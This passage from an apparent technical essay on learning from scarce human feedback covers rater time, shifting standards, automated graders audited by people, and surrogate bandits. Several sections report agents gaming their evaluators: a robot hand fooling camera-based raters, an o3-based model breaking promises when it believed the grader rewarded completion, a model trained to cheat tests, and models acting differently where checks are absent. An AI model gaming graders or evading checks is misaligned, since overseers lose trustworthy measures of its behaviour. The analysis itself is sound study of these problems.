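The once-per-episode result assumes that somebody can grade a single step. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames as from clips. Clips shorter than one or two seconds saved the raters little time, since comparisons took three to five seconds on average anyway. In the game Q\*bert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because even short clips were confusing.

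If a rater has to watch all 20 steps of a trip to grade one of them, grading that step takes as long as scoring the whole trip. The regret bound still holds, but it counts queries rather than the rater's time.

The bound doesn't hold if the right grade depends on what happened earlier, because the model allows only one average reward for each combination of state, action and step. The designer could include the recent past in the state, but with four possible actions, including the last five actions turns each state into 1,024 states and multiplies the √(SAH³T) bound by 32.

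Scores for whole episodes avoid this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* gives a regret bound of order √T for such scores when the transitions are known. But the printed bound divides by a number that is always zero, because adding the same list of weights to every score level leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the data can't determine the weights. Fixing one level's weights at zero would correct this particular flaw.

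### Queries that take different amounts of time

Efroni and colleagues allow some queries in bandit problems to use more of the budget than others, but only if the amount is known for each arm. The time a rater needs depends on the individual case. Casper and colleagues note that including long conversations means collecting fewer judgements or less careful ones.

An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases may also be choosing the cases that take longest to grade. If each takes five times as long as an average case, the time budgeted for 400 average gradings is enough for only 80. By the T/√B law, regret is then about 2.2 times as high as the designer expected. On the other hand, a rater who has just watched a trip can probably grade several of its steps quickly. This favours CBM's method of asking many questions about one episode, although its query count doesn't reflect the time saved compared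 with asking about separate trips.

### Standards and behaviour that change

Raters' attention declines over a session, as Casper and colleagues note, so the same clip may get a different grade late in the session. What people want from a system can also change. CBM gives old and new answers the same weight, so its interval may be narrow around an outdated average.

In a bandit problem with fixed rewards and no contexts, an agent loses nothing by making all its queries at the start, but it can lose a lot if the rewards change later. Suppose the better of two arms becomes the worse one halfway through 10,000 rounds, with a gap of 0.1. An agent with no queries left can't detect the change, and loses a total reward of 500 over the remaining 5,000 rounds. The results for adversarial rewards allow for such changes, but they measure the agent's loss only against the best single action over the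 whole run.

Early labels can also become inadequate because the agent's behaviour changes. In one test, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons made at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The game's rules and scoring had stayed the same, but the agent now behaved in ways that the early clips didn't cover.

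### When the agent can influence its rating

In the budget model, the agent chooses which rewards to see but can't affect their values, which may not hold when people provide the rewards. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, so it appeared to be grasping the object. Similarly, language models trained on human approval can sound confident when they are wrong, and raters may reward the confidence.

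Optimisation makes this worse because it favours whatever the rater overrates. Suppose all actions are equally good, and the rater's biases across them are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that picks the action with the highest average grade will pick one that is overrated by about 0.10 if there are 4 actions, and by about 0.32 if there are 1,000. A more capable agent can choose among more actions, so it has more errors to exploit.

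An agent may also learn to aim for the grader's approval directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They did the following:

1. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed.
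2. They gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.
3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 other coding tests, the models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as training went on, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

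All these graders were automated, and the o3 versions were intermediate, but the difficulty applies to human graders too. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers, so more queries to the same grader can't distinguish them. An agent can therefore have low regret by the grader's scores and high regret by the intended reward. Højmark and colleagues add that penalising bad behaviour may teach a model that follows the grader only what the grader checks in that setting.

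### Automated graders with human checks

A common way to save human effort is to have a language model grade everything and people check a sample. Automated grades are nearly free, but they bring back the problem of bias. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, study a company choosing between customer-service systems. In their example, an automated grade costs $0.01 and a human one $0.20. They prove that if the grader's bias can differ between systems, no number of automated grades can guarantee finding the best one. Any method without human checks will, in some case, choose wrongly at least half of the time.

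Choosing what to check can introduce its own bias. Suppose half of a system's replies get high automated grades and 90% of these are good, while the other half get low grades and 30% of these are good. Overall, 60% of the replies are good. But if people check 10% of the highly graded replies and 90% of the others, only 36% of the replies they check are good, and checking more replies at the same rates won't bring that figure closer to 60%.

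Ao and colleagues correct this by weighting each check by the inverse of its probability. Each reply's corrected score is

automated grade + (human grade − automated grade)/ρ if a person checks it, and the automated grade alone if not,

where ρ is the probability of a check. For example, if a reply has an automated grade of 0.9, a true value of 0.6 and a 10% chance of a check, its score is 0.9 nine times out of ten and −2.1 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The correction works however bad the grader is, as long as the company knows each probability and none of them is zero. It still treats the human grade as the truth, so it removes the machine's bias but not the person's.

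*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) shows in simulations that confidence intervals built with randomised human checks stayed valid even when the correlation between the automated graders' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. Bad graders make the intervals wider, so people have to do more checks.

### How much human work a grader saves

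The saving depends on the correlation between automated and human grades. If the correlation is c and automated grades are unlimited, the number of human grades needed is multiplied by 1 − c². *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for good-or-bad grades, c² is at most 1/2 when the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, so the number of human grades can fall by at most half. If the same limit applied to the bandit example, 400 human answers would be as informative as at most 800 without automated grades, and regret would fall only from 1,000 to about 710.

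Savings can be much smaller in practice. *The RAT* (2026) added 5,000 automated judgements to 200 human ones, which narrowed the confidence interval only from 0.094 to 0.080. About 76 more human judgements would have had the same effect, assuming the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of human judgements. The automated grader approved too many bad answers. A more accurate grader can help more, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) identifies conditions in which corrected automated grades give a more precise result than human grades alone.

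High agreement with people does not rule out bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that agrees with people 85% of the time may overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. So its scores alone can reliably rank two models only if those scores differ by more than 30 points.

Small details of the set-up can bias an automated grader. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a grader's instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, the grader accepted answers far more often than people did, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. When most were rejections, it accepted answers about as often as people did. Balancing the examples removed the inflation.

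A few human labels can also correct a grader that is too generous. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant documents are to a topic. Sixteen human labels per topic removed most of the upward bias and raised a standard measure of agreement (where 1 is perfect) by about 0.10 to 0.17. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. These labels probably showed where the human assessors drew the lines between grades, which the written guidelines left open.

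### Choosing what to check after seeing a cheap signal

An agent can also use an easily collected signal to decide when to ask a person while it is still learning. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study a contextual bandit problem in which every action produces a surrogate and a primary outcome. The agent always sees the surrogate first, but it can see the primary outcome, which defines the reward, in only B of T rounds. A health app, for example, can count a user's steps automatically, but broader effects on health are harder to measure.

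Their algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit (ASB), keeps a weight for each of N candidate policies. In each round, it does the following:

1. It picks an action at random according to the policies' weights, with a little extra exploration.
2. It works out how much the outcome of this action would help it compare the policies. If they all choose the same action, the outcome is no help.
3. It sees the surrogate, predicts the primary outcome from it and estimates how large the error is likely to be.
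4. It asks for the primary outcome with a probability that is higher when the outcome would help the comparison and the prediction is uncertain.
5. It corrects the prediction by inverse weighting, as Ao and colleagues do, and updates the policies' weights.

With A actions, the regret relative to the best candidate policy is at most of order

√(AT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)),

up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the predictions are poor. Lee and Kosorok also prove a lower bound with the same factor √(T/B). Apart from logarithms, the main term is T√(A/B), the same as for an agent with no surrogate at all. In the worst case, the surrogate carries no useful information, so a cheap signal can't improve the law in general.

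Seeing what happened before deciding whether to query can help a lot on some problems. Suppose a car can drive in two ways. In light traffic, both earn a reward of 0.5. In heavy traffic, one earns 1 and the other 0, but the car doesn't know which. It learns how heavy the traffic was only after the trip. An agent that can wait for this information saves its query for the first trip in heavy traffic and learns which way is better, so its expected regret is at most 1/2. An agent that has to decide before it knows about the traffic uses most of its queries on trips in light traffic, where they don't show which way is better. With 10 queries, 10,000 trips and heavy traffic on 5% of them, its expected regret is at least 125 for whichever of the two possible reward assignments is worse for it.

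An agent can tell from the traffic when a human grade would be informative, but not which way of driving is better. Agents in Efroni and colleagues' model already have a similar advantage because they choose their queries after seeing the whole episode.

Lee and Kosorok tested ASB on data from a video app. The surrogate was whether a user watched for more than seven seconds, and the primary outcome was the share of the video they watched. They compared ASB with a version that ignored the surrogate when deciding whether to query the primary outcome. ASB's advantage was clearest when the agent could observe 4% to 8% of the primary outcomes. With smaller budgets, the initial learning phase used most of the queries, and with larger ones both versions observed plenty of outcomes.

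If an automated grade is the surrogate and a human grade is the primary outcome, these results favour checking cases where the automated grade is unreliable and the human grade could change a decision. Random checks of apparently safe cases are still necessary, because the automated grader may be confidently wrong. The guarantee assumes that checking doesn't affect later outcomes. A model that learns which cases people check, and behaves differently in the others, would violate this assumption.

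### More answers or better ones

A defender of the budget theory can reply that it only concerns how many answers an agent needs, and that designers can combine it with methods for improving each answer. A query could go to a panel of experts, or to a rater assisted by another AI system. Asghari and colleagues suggest that when answers are too complex to compare directly, people could check an AI's explanation of why one is better. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues for expert ratings in areas such as safety and mental health, where evaluation involves normative judgement.

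The reply is right, but it leaves out that better grades usually take longer, which leaves time for fewer of them. As a rough calculation, suppose a quick grade takes one minute and has a bias of up to 0.05, while a careful one takes four minutes and has half the bias. With 4 arms and B grades, the loss per round is about √(4/B) from having few grades, plus up to twice the bias.

| Rater time | Quick grades | Loss per round | Careful grades | Loss per round |
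|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 minutes | 400 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 minutes | 1,600 | 0.15 | 400 | 0.15 |
| 6,400 minutes | 6,400 | 0.125 | 1,600 | 0.10 |

When time is very short, the number of answers matters more. With more time, bias accounts for most of the loss, so careful grades become the better choice. Once a confidence interval is much narrower than the likely bias, another answer from the same rater adds little, and the time is better spent on a different rater or a more thorough check.

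This calculation relies on the bias staying fixed. If the agent learns to influence its raters, the bias grows during training, and an estimate from the early rounds will be too low. The designer then has to keep measuring the raters' errors, which takes some of the same scarce human time.
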